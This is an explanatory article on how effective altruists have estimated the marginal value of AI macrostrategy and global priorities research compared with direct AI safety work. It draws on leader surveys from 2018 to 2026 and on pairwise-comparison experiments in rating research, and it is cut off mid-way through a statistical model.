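# Estimates of the marginal value of AI macrostrategy and global priorities research

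## What is being valued, and against what

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time. Many of them regard advanced AI as one of the most serious problems of the coming decades. Some work directly on making AI safe, and others study which problems and approaches deserve effort. Since the late 2010s, members of the movement have tried several times to compare what one more person or dollar would add to each kind of work.

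### The kinds of work

Macrostrategy research asks which large-scale goals, risks and approaches deserve effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pioneered it, according to *Macrostrategy*, an entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. *Macrostrategy research*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a loose set of efforts to explore new issues, propose priorities and work out what kind of future to aim for, and notes that the field has no single agreed name. Today most of it is about AI. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technical progress into a decade, and goes through the problems that would then arrive close together: AI takeover, new weapons, concentration of power, the standing of digital minds and the governance of space. It argues that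 other people should start work on these problems, and does not solve any of them itself.

Global priorities research is research into how to allocate finite resources most cost-effectively, according to EA Forum's *Global priorities research*. 80,000 Hours' *Global priorities research* divides the field into a foundational part, mostly moral philosophy and economics, and an applied part. A foundational question is how reducing the risk of human extinction compares with other ways of doing good, and an applied question is which particular risk is biggest and cheapest to reduce. One product of the field is the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a software tool that the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities developed to evaluate interventions in global health, animal welfare and existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent loss).

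The two fields overlap on foundational questions. For example, the hypothesis that we live at the "hinge of history", an unusually influential time, appears on the EA Forum as an example of both. But a comparison of bed nets with farm-animal campaigns is global priorities research that has nothing to do with AI. A detailed scenario of how AI development might go is macrostrategy, even if it ranks no causes. "Strategy research" is a convenient name for both fields, and it fits the definition in Stein-Perlman (2023), *Framing AI strategy*: research done to inform interventions.

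Direct AI safety work is meant to reduce the risk itself. For example, the Alignment Research Center, led by Paul Christiano, is working on a theoretical backup plan for aligning AI (getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend) in case today's methods fail completely (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

Strategy research and direct work overlap. Redwood Research mainly works on controlling and aligning AI systems, but its staff also publish on alignment strategy. Forethought, a strategy group, planned for 2026 to support technical research on detecting "secret loyalties" in AI systems and to keep advising companies on how their models should behave. A "strategy hire" may therefore spend part of the year on something close to direct work, and an estimate of that person's value will include that work.

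### Who does it, and who pays

The two institutes best known for this research, both at Oxford, have closed. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded in 2005, closed on 16 April 2024. The university's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Forethought's *Donate* page mentions a third loss, the worldview investigations team at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.

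What remains is mostly small nonprofits, with probably only dozens of people doing dedicated AI macrostrategy between them:

- Forethought is the clearest current case of an organisation built around AI macrostrategy, in the judgement of 80,000 Hours. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) set out a baseline budget of $4.1 million for 2026, for about 13 full-time posts, and an expanded one of $5.1 million for about 16. Coefficient Giving and another grantmaker, Longview Philanthropy, have endorsed it to donors in their networks.
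- The AI Futures Project, under the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, writes scenarios of AI development. It lives mainly on money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor. The fund gave it $1.44 million in 2025, and private donors another $3.05 million, according to the AI Futures Project (2025). Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* reviewed, proposes that the United States and China cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier AI research.
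- Rethink Priorities has a worldview investigations team, which is closer to traditional global priorities research, and a newer AI strategy team.
- The Center on Long-Term Risk, ACS Research, Macroscopic Ventures and teams at the Future of Life Institute and the Foresight Institute do some macrostrategy among other things. So do Longview and Coefficient Giving themselves.

Both versions of Forethought's budget imply that the work costs roughly $320,000 a year per full-time post, including overheads and programme spending. The short list of funders also matters, because grantmakers such as Coefficient Giving support strategy research and their own grants are part of the money it might redirect.

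### Where the value comes from

Strategy research does most of its good by changing how other people use their resources. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with health spending. Saving one more life through healthcare in a rich country costs over $1 million, while saving one in sub-Saharan Africa with antimalarial bed nets costs less than $10,000. A health foundation that learned this and moved its budget to bed nets could save about 100 times as many lives. The researchers who persuaded it could claim credit only for the additional lives saved.

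Five quantities then decide what a piece of research is worth:

- the influenceable money, meaning the part of a funder's yearly spending that the research could redirect (or, for careers, the number of people);
- uptake, the chance that the decision-maker changes course because of it;
- counterfactual years, or how much sooner the change comes than it would have come anyway;
- the effectiveness ratio, which is the good a dollar does in the recommended use divided by the good it does now;
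- the cost of the research.

Rethink Priorities built its *A model estimating the value of research influencing funders* from much the same list. In the simplest form, the good done per research dollar, counted in dollars left in their present use, is

influenceable money × uptake × counterfactual years × (effectiveness ratio − 1) ÷ cost.

The charity evaluator GiveWell reasons similarly about trials. In *How does research affect philanthropy*, Brown considers a trial that costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of leading GiveWell to move $10 million a year for ten years. The money would move from a programme ten times as good as handing out cash to one eleven times as good, an effectiveness ratio of 1.1. Ignoring the discount for later years, each dollar spent on the trial does as much good as $1.50 spent on the existing programme. Such a small improvement is enough because it applies to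 so much money over ten years. But if GiveWell would have found the better programme five years later without the trial, the figure drops to 75 cents, and the trial does less good than spending the same money on the existing programme.

It is easy to get counterfactual years wrong by comparing the actual world with one where the research never happens. Giving What We Can, which promotes effective giving, says this comparison is generally wrong for medical research, even though it is the obvious one to make.

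The formula leaves out effects that no single funder's budget captures, such as those of a paper that creates a new field or draws able people into an existing one. Technical safety work also depends on others, since a safety technique helps only if the companies building AI use it. *We need holistic AI macrostrategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that many alignment researchers have no worked-out idea of how their results would reach an organisation building advanced AI. Strategy work depends on others more, because an alignment result can go straight into a system, while a strategy result usually has to change somebody's plans first, and then those plans have to work.

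### Average and marginal value

The average value of a field is the total value of its work divided by the number of people in it. The marginal value is what the next person would add. Suppose ten strategy researchers have together produced work worth $50 million, and an eleventh would bring the total to $51 million. The average is $5 million and the marginal value is $1 million. Suppose a hundred safety researchers have produced work worth $200 million, and one more would add $2 million. Judged by average value, strategy looks two and a half times as good, but someone choosing a career today would do twice as much good in safety.

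A field with a good record can be in this position. The record is evidence that the work can succeed, but only weak evidence about the value of the next hire. Researchers tend to take the most promising questions first, and Rethink Priorities warns that the most useful opportunities to change a funder's mind through research may run out in the same way. Some achievements also can't be repeated, such as early writers on AI risk helping to create the field that now works on it. But the value of further work can also rise, because new questions can open up. Forethought argues that ideas of this sort now have a better path to influence than they used to, since people in AI companies and government are already interested in them.

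Estimates of average value are still common, because the past is easier to study. In an attempt to estimate the value of research on tropical diseases, Giving What We Can says that it wants a marginal, forward-looking estimate, but that most available analysis is average or backward-looking, so it uses that analysis as a step towards one.

Surveys have a similar problem. For *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), 80,000 Hours asked leaders of effective altruist organisations what payment would make up for losing a typical recent hire for three years. The median answer for a junior post was $450,000, but 80,000 Hours cautioned that finding the next hire could be worth quite a bit less. In the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, respondents estimated how much more an organisation's preferred candidate was worth than its second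 choice, and the average was $88,737. The respondents and questions differed, so the gap between the two figures is not a precise measure of anything. The second question is much more relevant to an applicant whose place a runner-up would otherwise fill.

### The units

Estimates of the value of strategy research come in four main units.

A donation-equivalent is the amount of extra donations that a respondent considers as valuable as a given person. In the 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours asked how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add someone able to get a job in AI strategy research or, separately, in technical safety research. The answers depend on what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some respondents may have assumed it would give less that year to work on the long-term future, and others that it would give less to global health thirty years later. 80,000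 Hours has also measured its own programmes in "donor dollars", each worth roughly a dollar given to the effective altruism movement's long-term fund. It notes that diminishing returns, a shifting margin and wide disagreement about the value of extra funding make the figure uncertain.

Instead of assigning monetary values, a rater might judge that one paper is worth ten times another. Such ratios can be easier to judge, but they don't account for the resources used to produce each paper. If the better paper took twenty times as long, it produced less value per hour of work.

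Cost per unit of health usually means dollars per disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which combines years lost to early death with years lived in ill health. This measure suits research on bed nets but works poorly for research on AI macrostrategy, because researchers must decide how many future lives to count before they can convert a lower risk of extinction into DALYs.

The last unit is a share of a portfolio. GiveWell directs 10–20% of its funding to research and evaluation, according to Brown. A funder who allocates well keeps adding to research until the next dollar there does no more good than the next dollar elsewhere. At that point, research and grants are about equally valuable at the margin, so the smaller share for research doesn't imply that it matters less.

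Converting one unit into another requires answering questions on which the people who made the estimates disagree. Suppose a leader values a hire at $1 million in donations. GiveWell estimates that its recommended charities avert a DALY for $50 to $100, so if the money would otherwise have gone to them, the hire is worth 10,000 to 20,000 DALYs. Median ratings from leaders in the 2018 survey imply that a dollar to the movement's Long-Term Future Fund does about 33 times as much good as a dollar to the Global Development Fund. If the money would have gone to the Long-Term Future Fund, and the Global Development Fund does as much good per dollar as GiveWell's charities, the hire is worth 330,000 to 660,000 DALYs. 80,000 Hours also asked a small group of people working on global health and animal welfare, whose median ratings imply a multiple of about three, which would make the hire worth 30,000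 to 60,000 DALYs.

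## What community leaders say a strategy researcher is worth

The 2018 80,000 Hours survey of leaders provides the most direct comparison of a strategy researcher with a technical safety researcher. The survey is now old, and one of the employers in the question has since closed. Surveys in 2019, 2024 and 2026 covered related questions, such as how much a hire is worth when a runner-up could do the job, and how the movement should divide its effort.

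### The 2018 survey

80,000 Hours tried to survey at least one person from every organisation that had full-time staff and founders who strongly identified with effective altruism. Thirty-seven people responded, about two thirds of those it approached. Most answered at the EA Leaders Forum, an invitation-only meeting in Oakland in June 2018. Four respondents worked at Open Philanthropy, two at the Future of Humanity Institute and two at the Global Priorities Institute. There was one each from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), OpenAI, DeepMind and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which all did some technical safety research. The sample probably leaned towards people who did or funded strategy research.

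80,000 Hours described five hypothetical people and asked, for each type, what Open Philanthropy should "be willing to pay today to immediately add someone to the community." One could get a job on a strategy research team at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Future of Humanity Institute. Another could get a job doing technical safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. Eighteen people answered, the lowest number for any question in the survey.

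| Person added | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy researcher | $190,000 | $1.43M | $3.95M | $10M |
| AI technical safety researcher | $350,000 | $2.5M | $3.29M | $8.2M |
| Senior security official with an AI job in the US government | $450,000 | $2.5M | $11.83M | $21.5M |
| Biosecurity policy researcher | $250,000 | $950,000 | $1.6M | $3.8M |
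| China specialist | $70,000 | $1M | $2.13M | $5.9M |

These prices are for someone good enough to be hired by a leading employer, not a typical applicant. The person also comes from outside the community, so no other organisation loses a colleague. The question leaves out salary. A post at Forethought costs roughly $320,000 a year today, so $1.43 million pays for about four and a half years of work, and it matters a great deal whether a respondent meant the price to be on top of the cost of employing the person.

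Two respondents to the 80,000 Hours survey gave an opinion on the value of global priorities research, although 80,000 Hours did not ask them to put a price on a researcher in the field. A comments box let respondents propose a new fund and state how large a donation to it would match $1,000 given to the EA Community Fund, which pays for movement building. One proposed a fund for priorities research and wrote $800. Another proposed a fund for prioritisation research and quick investigations of new areas, and wrote $1,000. Per dollar, they rated their own proposals at only 1.25 and 1 times the community fund, while the median respondent rated the Long-Term Future Fund at about 1.67 times.

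### Why the mean and the median disagree

Community leaders' mean estimate of a strategy researcher's value was 1.2 times their mean estimate for a technical safety researcher, but the median for strategy was 0.57 times the median for technical safety. The range of answers about strategy researchers extended both lower and higher.

The mean for the strategy researcher depends heavily on the highest answers. Eighteen answers with a mean of $3.95 million add up to about $71 million. The nine lowest were each at or below the median of $1.43 million, so they total at most $13 million. The nine highest must therefore total at least $58 million, over 80% of the sum. For technical safety research, the same calculation shows that the nine highest answers make up at least 62% of a total of $59 million. The two totals differ by only $12 million, so a single respondent who valued the strategy researcher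 $12 million above the technical one could account for strategy's whole lead in the mean.

Answers of that size do occur in these surveys. In the previous year's survey, 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), the mean value of a senior hire was $7.6 million, or $3.6 million without one outlier, and the median was $1 million. With about two dozen respondents, the outlier must have been around $100 million.

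Whether the mean or the median is better depends on why the answers vary. Rethink Priorities, which ran the 2024 survey, prefers means because they capture the total value of hires. That makes sense when each leader is valuing a different hire at a different organisation, since some hires may be worth twenty times as much as others. But in 2018 all 18 respondents were valuing the same imaginary strategy researcher, so their answers differed because of disagreement, confusion or both. The mean is a reasonable estimate of the researcher's value if each respondent was equally likely to be right, but the median is safer if a few misread the question or gave a large number on a hunch.

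Measuring value in dollars also distorts averages. A respondent who thinks that Open Philanthropy's spare money does little good will put a high dollar value on every researcher, and high values dominate a mean. Suppose one such leader values a strategy researcher at $10 million and a technical researcher at $5 million, while two others each value the strategy researcher at $500,000 and the technical researcher at $1 million. Two of the three think the technical researcher is twice as valuable, but the means are $3.7 million for strategy and $2.3 million for technical work.

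Taking the ratio between each respondent's two prices would be better, because the value of money cancels out. Nobody outside 80,000 Hours can do this, since it kept individual answers private and published only summaries. My best reading of those summaries is that a typical leader in 2018 probably valued the technical researcher more and that a minority valued strategy researchers very highly, though I would be overconfident if I concluded much more than that.

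The same leaders each chose up to six skills that the movement needed most over the next five years. Nineteen chose technical expertise in machine learning and AI, and 15 chose the drive to work out what matters most and set the right priorities. In 2017, the closest equivalent to the priorities option had 21 votes and machine learning had 14, although 80,000 Hours had worded the former more broadly, as good calibration, wide knowledge and the ability to work out what is important. Philosophers got no votes in 2018. 80,000 Hours attributed this to a glut of philosophy graduates in the movement, which would make the result a judgement about the value of adding another philosopher rather than about what philosophers had already contributed.

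### What it would take to give up a recent hire

In its 2018 question about losing a typical recent hire for three years, 80,000 Hours specified that the person would not work for anyone else in that time. The median answer was $3 million for a senior hire and $450,000 for a junior one. Nine of the 27 people who answered for a senior hire gave a figure of $10 million or more.

Few of these hires were strategy researchers. Typical senior roles were director of operations, director of research and chief executive, and typical junior ones included research assistant, events organiser and web developer. But the answers help show how far to trust leaders' estimates of what a hire is worth in money.

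There are some reasons to doubt these figures. 80,000 Hours described the results as very similar to those of 2017, and the means were close, but the median for a senior hire had tripled from $1 million to $3 million, and the junior median had risen from $250,000. As 80,000 Hours pointed out, permanently adding a strategy researcher to the community should also be worth more than keeping a hire for three years, yet the median price for the researcher was less than half that for the senior hire. High discount rates could explain only part of this. The median leader would have exchanged one good hire now for two arriving two years later, which implies a discount rate of 41% a year. Even at that rate, the first three years of a long and steady career contain only about 64% of its value.

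80,000 Hours also asked six people at charities working on animal welfare and global poverty the same question. Their medians were $275,000 for a senior hire and $37,500 for a junior one, less than a tenth of the main group's figures. A greater shortage of money doesn't seem to explain the difference. On a common scale from 1 to 5, staff at such charities rated their shortage of funding at 2.6 and of talent at 3.6, while the main group's averages were equivalent to 2.5 and 3.8. Six people is a very small sample, but groups that report similar shortages can evidently put very different dollar values on a hire.

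80,000 Hours warned readers not to change their views much because of these answers. Many respondents had given a gut reaction, and some may have remembered the previous year's results. Respondents were also giving up hypothetical future donations, and would have answered differently about money already in their budgets. In the 2017 survey, many people gave 1/x where they meant x on one of the harder questions.

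80,000 Hours returned to the subject in *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019), which gives four possible explanations: the leaders were wrong, hires differ greatly in quality, the organisations could raise money easily, or keeping someone saves the cost of finding a replacement. It thought mistakes were likely. Leaders can easily picture losing a colleague, but find it harder to picture how they would adapt or what they would do with a large sum of money. They may also forget that a departure frees some of a manager's time. Other mistakes would make the answers too low. For example, a leader who thinks only about the next three years will miss that a junior hire may later become a senior manager or do good work elsewhere.

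Easy fundraising makes the figures particularly hard to use. An organisation that can raise whatever it needs has little use for another million dollars, so its leader will ask for a great deal of money before giving up a colleague. The high answer then reflects how little extra money is worth to that organisation, and the hire may be unexceptional. In theory the leader could pass the money on to a needier group, but the question made this easy to overlook.

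### Why they did not hire faster

These organisations valued a junior employee at $450,000 in donations, yet they turned away applicants who looked qualified. In October 2018, the surveyors' account on the EA Forum responded to this apparent contradiction. 80000_Hours (2018), in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, estimated that the organisations had made 30 to 50 hires over the previous year, and argued that the survey had measured the value of people who had already worked out well, which a new hire might not. The organisation would first have to find, train and learn to trust that person, which takes time senior staff could otherwise spend making grants or writing reports.

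Most of the organisations had fewer than 30 staff and could absorb only a few newcomers a year. If an organisation has three places to fill, a better candidate for one of them is very valuable, but the fourth-best applicant gets no offer, however able. One bad hire can also undo the work of several good ones, which is a reason to hire slowly even when the average hire is worth having.

Some readers thought this explanation undermined the numbers. One pointed out that someone choosing between a job offer and earning to donate needs an estimate of a new hire's value in advance, since they still have to be trained and build trust, and may turn out to be a poor fit. The staff member who wrote the question replied that about half the costs of hiring have usually been incurred by the time an employer makes an offer. The staff member had asked about past hires because leaders can judge their value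 more reliably, but conceded that the framing was probably a mistake.

Research organisations seem to have been especially short of management. In the 2019 survey by the Centre for Effective Altruism, one respondent said their organisation could hire more researchers if it could offer better supervision and guidance on research priorities. Another said their organisation was extremely limited by how few people could work out what to do at a high level. A strategy researcher who can work alone and help to direct others is therefore worth much more than one who needs close supervision, but the 2018 price for someone "able to get a job" does not distinguish between them.

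### When a runner-up could do the job

In 80,000 Hours' formula, the value of a hire is the extra good the organisation does because of that person, minus salary, management time and any other costs of hiring. If somebody else would have taken the job, the formula also subtracts the value that the other person would have added.

In 80,000 Hours' illustration, three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each would use $100,000 worth of a manager's time. After that cost, they add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate looks extraordinary, adding five times as much as the runner-up while producing only 36% more. But hiring the best candidate instead of the runner-up adds $40,000 a year, whether or not the management cost is counted. For an applicant who would displace a runner-up, that difference is more useful than the ratio.

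Rethink Priorities came closer to measuring this value in 2024 by surveying 25 attendees of the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who run organisations that build and fund the movement. It asked how much compensation they would need in a typical hiring round to be just willing to take their second choice instead of their first, and how much to leave the post empty. It also asked how much money the whole community would need in exchange for a person with the same lifetime potential as a typical hire.

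| Mean answer | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| First choice instead of runner-up | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Post filled instead of left empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| Equivalent person joins the community | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

The first choice's advantage over the runner-up is 33% of the value of filling a junior post and 31% for a senior one, so roughly two thirds of what a hire appears to add would have come from the runner-up anyway. The typical first choice may add even less than this suggests, because the figures are means and a few posts where the best candidate was far ahead could account for much of the gap. The median second choice for a junior post was worth $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might barely cover the full cost of a hire.

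Leaders value a hire to their own organisation at well below the averages in the earlier surveys, which were over $1 million for a junior hire and over $7 million for a senior one. The earlier respondents had imagined an existing employee doing no work for anyone for three years, without adjusting for a replacement, so the lower values aren't a sign that leaders had come to think less of their staff.

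The 2018 figure for a strategy researcher belongs with the last row of the table, because it is also the value of adding someone to the community. A person who is already in the community and takes a strategy post from a close runner-up adds much less than $1.43 million. How much less depends on the gap between the two candidates, and also on what the runner-up does instead. If the runner-up moves into technical safety research, their work there makes up for some of the value they would have added in the strategy post.

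One reader of the 2024 results thought the figures in the table were inconsistent. By those figures, a junior person would have to beat the runner-up for 23 separate posts before the gains matched the $2,037,500 for joining the community, which would take 69 years at three years a post. Rethink Priorities replied that the community figure should instead be compared with the value of filling a post, and that the typical respondent put it at about five times that value. People may also become more productive after their first job, or do good outside their jobs. This makes the answers more plausible, but it means most of a recruit's estimated value depends on guesses about the rest of their career.

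Replaceability changes the ranking of strategy and technical work only if it differs between the two fields. If a runner-up would supply two thirds of a hire's value in both, both figures shrink by the same proportion and technical research keeps its lead in the 2018 medians. To overturn that lead, the share of a hire's value that a runner-up could not supply would have to be about 1.75 times as large in strategy, for example 58% against 33%. That could well be true for some posts. 80,000 Hours expected the widest gaps between a hire and the runner-up where a job needs a rare set of skills and employers have already hired most of the people who have them, and dedicated AI macrostrategy still employs only dozens of people. However, a commenter in the 2018 discussion thought that good generalist researchers might be about as rare as good technical safety researchers, but that fewer applicants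 could rule themselves out of generalist work in advance. A strategy post might then attract many more applicants, though not necessarily a better runner-up. The leaders didn't estimate replaceability separately for the two fields, so we can't tell from the surveys whether it would reverse the ranking.

The 2024 answers also have weaknesses. Attendees had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and two wrote afterwards that they felt rushed. Individual answers typically ranged over a factor of 100 to 1,000. The organisers chose attendees with a focus on the movement's branding and funding, so few attendees may have had a strategy researcher in mind.

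### How leaders would divide the effort

Asking leaders how to divide a budget avoids the difficulty of putting a price on a person. In 2019, the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed 56 people invited to that year's Leaders Forum, and 33 responded. They said what percentage of the movement's resources should go to each area over the next five years, including money and the labour and influence of its thousand or so most engaged members. On average, they gave 54.3% to work on the long-term future, 23.5% to nearer-term causes such as global health, and 20.3% to "meta" work, which covered both movement building and research on cause prioritisation.

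Cause prioritisation alone received 9.4% in 2019. By 2024 its share had fallen to 5.5%, according to Rethink Priorities' comparison of the two surveys, while AI safety stayed at about the same level, at 26.8%. Leaders in 2024 would thus have given AI safety about five times as much as prioritisation research. Some of the fall may come from a change in the question, because the 2019 respondents were dividing people as well as money, and the 2024 respondents only money. Prioritisation research mostly uses skilled labour, so a leader could want just as many able people in it and still give it a smaller share of the money. The respondents also differed between the two surveys.

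We can't tell from a 5.5% share where the next dollar does more good without also knowing what each area was already receiving. Supporters of prioritisation research were asking for nearly triple its funding if it already had 2% of the money, but for a cut if it had 8%.

One result of the 2019 survey seems to make a stronger case for research on priorities. On average, respondents gave a 42.6% chance (median 36.5%) that some neglected cause deserved over 20% of the movement's resources. No area on the survey's list received an average of 20%, although the list split work on AI in two, according to how soon advanced AI might arrive. Many respondents therefore thought it quite possible that a neglected cause deserved more than any area on the list. But this is a reason to fund research only if the research can find the cause in time. One respondent gave a 5% chance that such a cause existed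 and a 2% chance that anyone would find it within five years. Others disputed what should count as a new cause, since a new angle on making AI go well could be a new cause or part of an existing one.

Readers objected to the guest list. Neither LessWrong, which had been invited the year before, nor Rethink Priorities, one of the main groups doing prioritisation research, had a representative at the forum. The Centre for Effective Altruism replied that a small team had chosen people who help shape the movement's direction, and acknowledged that the event leaned towards the long-term future. It would not list every organisation present because some preferred to keep their attendance private. Strategy research was still well represented, with 12 of the 33 respondents coming from Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute or the Global Priorities Institute.

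### The summit survey of 2026

The most recent survey took place in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders and thinkers working on existential risk and AI safety. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to make their answers public. They rated whether various risks and fields should get more or less of the community's resources, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

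AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize lasting power, had the highest average, at +0.78. Work on "better futures", which aims to make the future go well if humanity survives, averaged +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI, the risk that most technical safety research is meant to reduce, averaged −0.14. Respondents still gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

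Respondents who saw at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to do over 90% of 2025's jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more to address misaligned AI. Those who expected this later leaned substantially towards spending less, and their answers account for almost all of the negative average.

Attendees also picked up to three sub-fields, from a list of 14, that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Strategy research, if it was on the list, ranked below these, so the low ranking of technical research is not evidence that attendees favored strategy.

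The ratings of risks don't fill this gap. Human takeover and better futures are favourite subjects of macrostrategy researchers, but a respondent who wants more work on human takeover may want it done by lawyers and lobbyists. A respondent may also want less additional money for technical research simply because it already gets so much.

One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had pointed them towards memos by some of the group's most prominent members. Several widely read memos argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover. The critic argued that publishing the answers as the views of the field's leaders would mostly amplify what a few people already thought, and guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another critic listed five schools of thought that the guest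 list might have neglected, including academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI development. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

The first critic also found the rating question ambiguous. Some people may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one area means less for another, while others may have been happy for every area to grow. A slightly negative score for misaligned AI would be unsurprising if enough people assumed a fixed budget.

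The organiser accepted that the event drew on a particular community, but doubted that the memos had changed many answers. The team highlighted certain memos only at the start, and soon ranked memos by attendees' votes. Memos on the risks from aligned AI did well, and some of the team's early choices did worse. Many attendees had probably finished the survey before they read the memos, and would have thought about these questions long before. Comparing attendees who answered before reading with those who answered afterwards would test whether the memos changed answers, but the organiser did not have full data on the order.

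## How researchers rate finished work against other work

Leaders who put a price on a hire have to guess what the person will do and what the money would otherwise have bought. Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which develops estimation tools, avoided both guesses by asking researchers to compare existing work. He ran two such experiments in 2022, one on research documents and one on AI safety grants. Both are part of his series *Estimating value*, which also includes an attempt to value a single researcher's output.

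### Comparing fifteen documents

For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Sempere recruited six researchers he thought highly of: Fin Moorhouse, Gavin Leech, Jaime Sevilla, Linch Zhang, Misha Yagudin and Ozzie Gooen. He expected the group to influence several million dollars of grants over time. Each spent one to two hours rating 15 documents, which ranged from a comment on the EA Forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory.

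An app showed the rater two documents at a time and asked for the ratio of the first's value to the second's, such as 10 or 0.01. The app chose the pairs by merge sort, a standard sorting method that splits a list into small groups, orders each one, and then merges the groups by repeatedly comparing the front items of two at a time. Fifteen documents make 105 possible pairs, but merge sort needs at most 45 comparisons. It also rules out circular answers, where a rater puts A above B, B above C, and C above A.

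Even when a rater ranks documents consistently, their estimates of how much more valuable one is than another can conflict. If C is four times as valuable as B, and B five times as valuable as A, then C should be 20 times as valuable as A, but a rater who compares C and A directly might say 8. To reconcile such estimates, Sempere gave a value of 1 to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a paper on how measures go wrong once people aim at them, because he thought it was very good but not unattainably so, and somewhere near the middle of the list. For each other document, he followed every chain of comparisons to this reference work that only rose or only fell in value, and took the geometric mean of the results.

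In his worked example, three chains lead from document B to the reference work A:

- The chain through X and Y has steps of 3, 2 and 10 times, which makes B worth 60.
- The chain through N has steps of 5 and 4 times, which makes B worth 20.
- The rater also compared B with A directly and said 25.

The geometric mean is the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, or about 31. An ordinary average would give 35, so the choice hardly matters here, but it matters a great deal when the chains disagree widely. Leech's answers put two of the documents 10 times apart by one chain and 50,000 times apart by another. The ordinary average of those two ratios is about 25,000 and the geometric mean is about 700, and there is no sign that Leech believed either figure.

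### Similar rankings, very different sizes

The six raters ranked the documents fairly similarly, with a few exceptions. Zhang rated a forum question he had written himself as pretty valuable, while Yagudin thought it was worth little. Zhang rated another of his own posts lower than most of the others did. Moorhouse rated a database of organisations working on existential risk higher than the others did, and the raters disagreed about a document called *Reversals in Psychology*.

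They agreed much less about how far apart the documents were. The gap between Moorhouse's best and worst documents was 5.1 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 130,000. Leech's was 12.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about four trillion. The average gap was 7.6 orders of magnitude. A funder needs to know the size of the gaps as well as the ranking, because choosing between one excellent paper and a hundred decent ones depends on how much better the excellent one is.

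Individual raters were also inconsistent. Yagudin rated the first of four documents 2 times as valuable as the second, the second 100 times as valuable as the third, and the third 2 times as valuable as the fourth. These ratings imply that the first is 400 times as valuable as the fourth, but when he compared the two directly in the app, he said 33. Leech had tried hard to be consistent, and Sempere thought Leech generally was, apart from lapses like the 10 and the 50,000.

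Very wide ranges may be reasonable. A commenter on the EA Forum version of the experiment found it easy to justify a gap of 11 orders of magnitude between *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and a short unfinished wiki entry. The book had 100,000 times as many readers, dealt with an issue over 1,000 times as important, and made 1,000 times as many new points. Multiplying the three gives 10¹¹. But this is closer to measuring the book's total reach than its counterfactual value. Most of that value probably came from a small number of people who changed careers or redirected their money, and the calculation doesn't include them.

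### Why the answers scattered

Part of the trouble was that some participants were unsure what "value" meant. Sempere later listed three possible meanings. Suppose two groups independently publish the same finding, and either report alone would have led a funder to do an extra $1 million worth of good. The total value of each report is $1 million. The counterfactual value of each is zero, because the other report would have had the same effect. The Shapley value, which splits the credit among contributors, is $500,000 each. Raters who agreed on the facts could still have given any of these answers.

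They also had only one to two hours for up to 45 comparisons, or 80 to 160 seconds each at the maximum. Sempere thought that people who spent longer would have been more consistent.

More time might not have been enough, though. A commenter who seems to have been one of the raters said they had very little intuition about the counterfactual impact of research without thinking deeply about each case. That impact depends on events such as a funder making a better decision because of a report, or a few people joining the movement after reading a blog post. A rater can judge the quality of an argument by reading it, but has to investigate to learn whether a grantmaker changed course. Without that information, the raters were probably scoring some mixture of quality, fame and the importance of the topic.

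Sempere thought that combining many noisy answers might bring the result closer to the truth, since each researcher knows something about the value of research, or that it might be a case of "garbage in, garbage out". Averaging reduces errors that differ from person to person but not errors the raters share, and these six moved in the same circles and one person had picked them. Sempere had hoped to use the group's ratings as a unit of research value and have forecasters predict how the group would rate new projects. After seeing the answers, he wanted to find better ways of asking for ratings before trying this.

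### Statistical repairs

Later that year, the statistician Jonas Moss took up the problem in *A peek at pairwise preference estimation in economics* (2022), which distinguishes two kinds of question. Economists mostly ask people which of two things they prefer, which shows the order of their preferences but not how strong they are. Sempere had asked for "graded" comparisons, in which people say how many times better one thing is than another. Moss traces that idea to Thurstone's work in 1927. Marketing researchers also use graded comparisons, but they limit how strongly a person can prefer one option, so no one could reach 12.6 orders of magnitude.

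Moss had already proposed a statistical model for Sempere's experiments in another post, *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*. Models of graded comparisons usually treat each answer as a true ratio blurred by some error:

log(answer) = log(value of first work) − log(value of second work) + error

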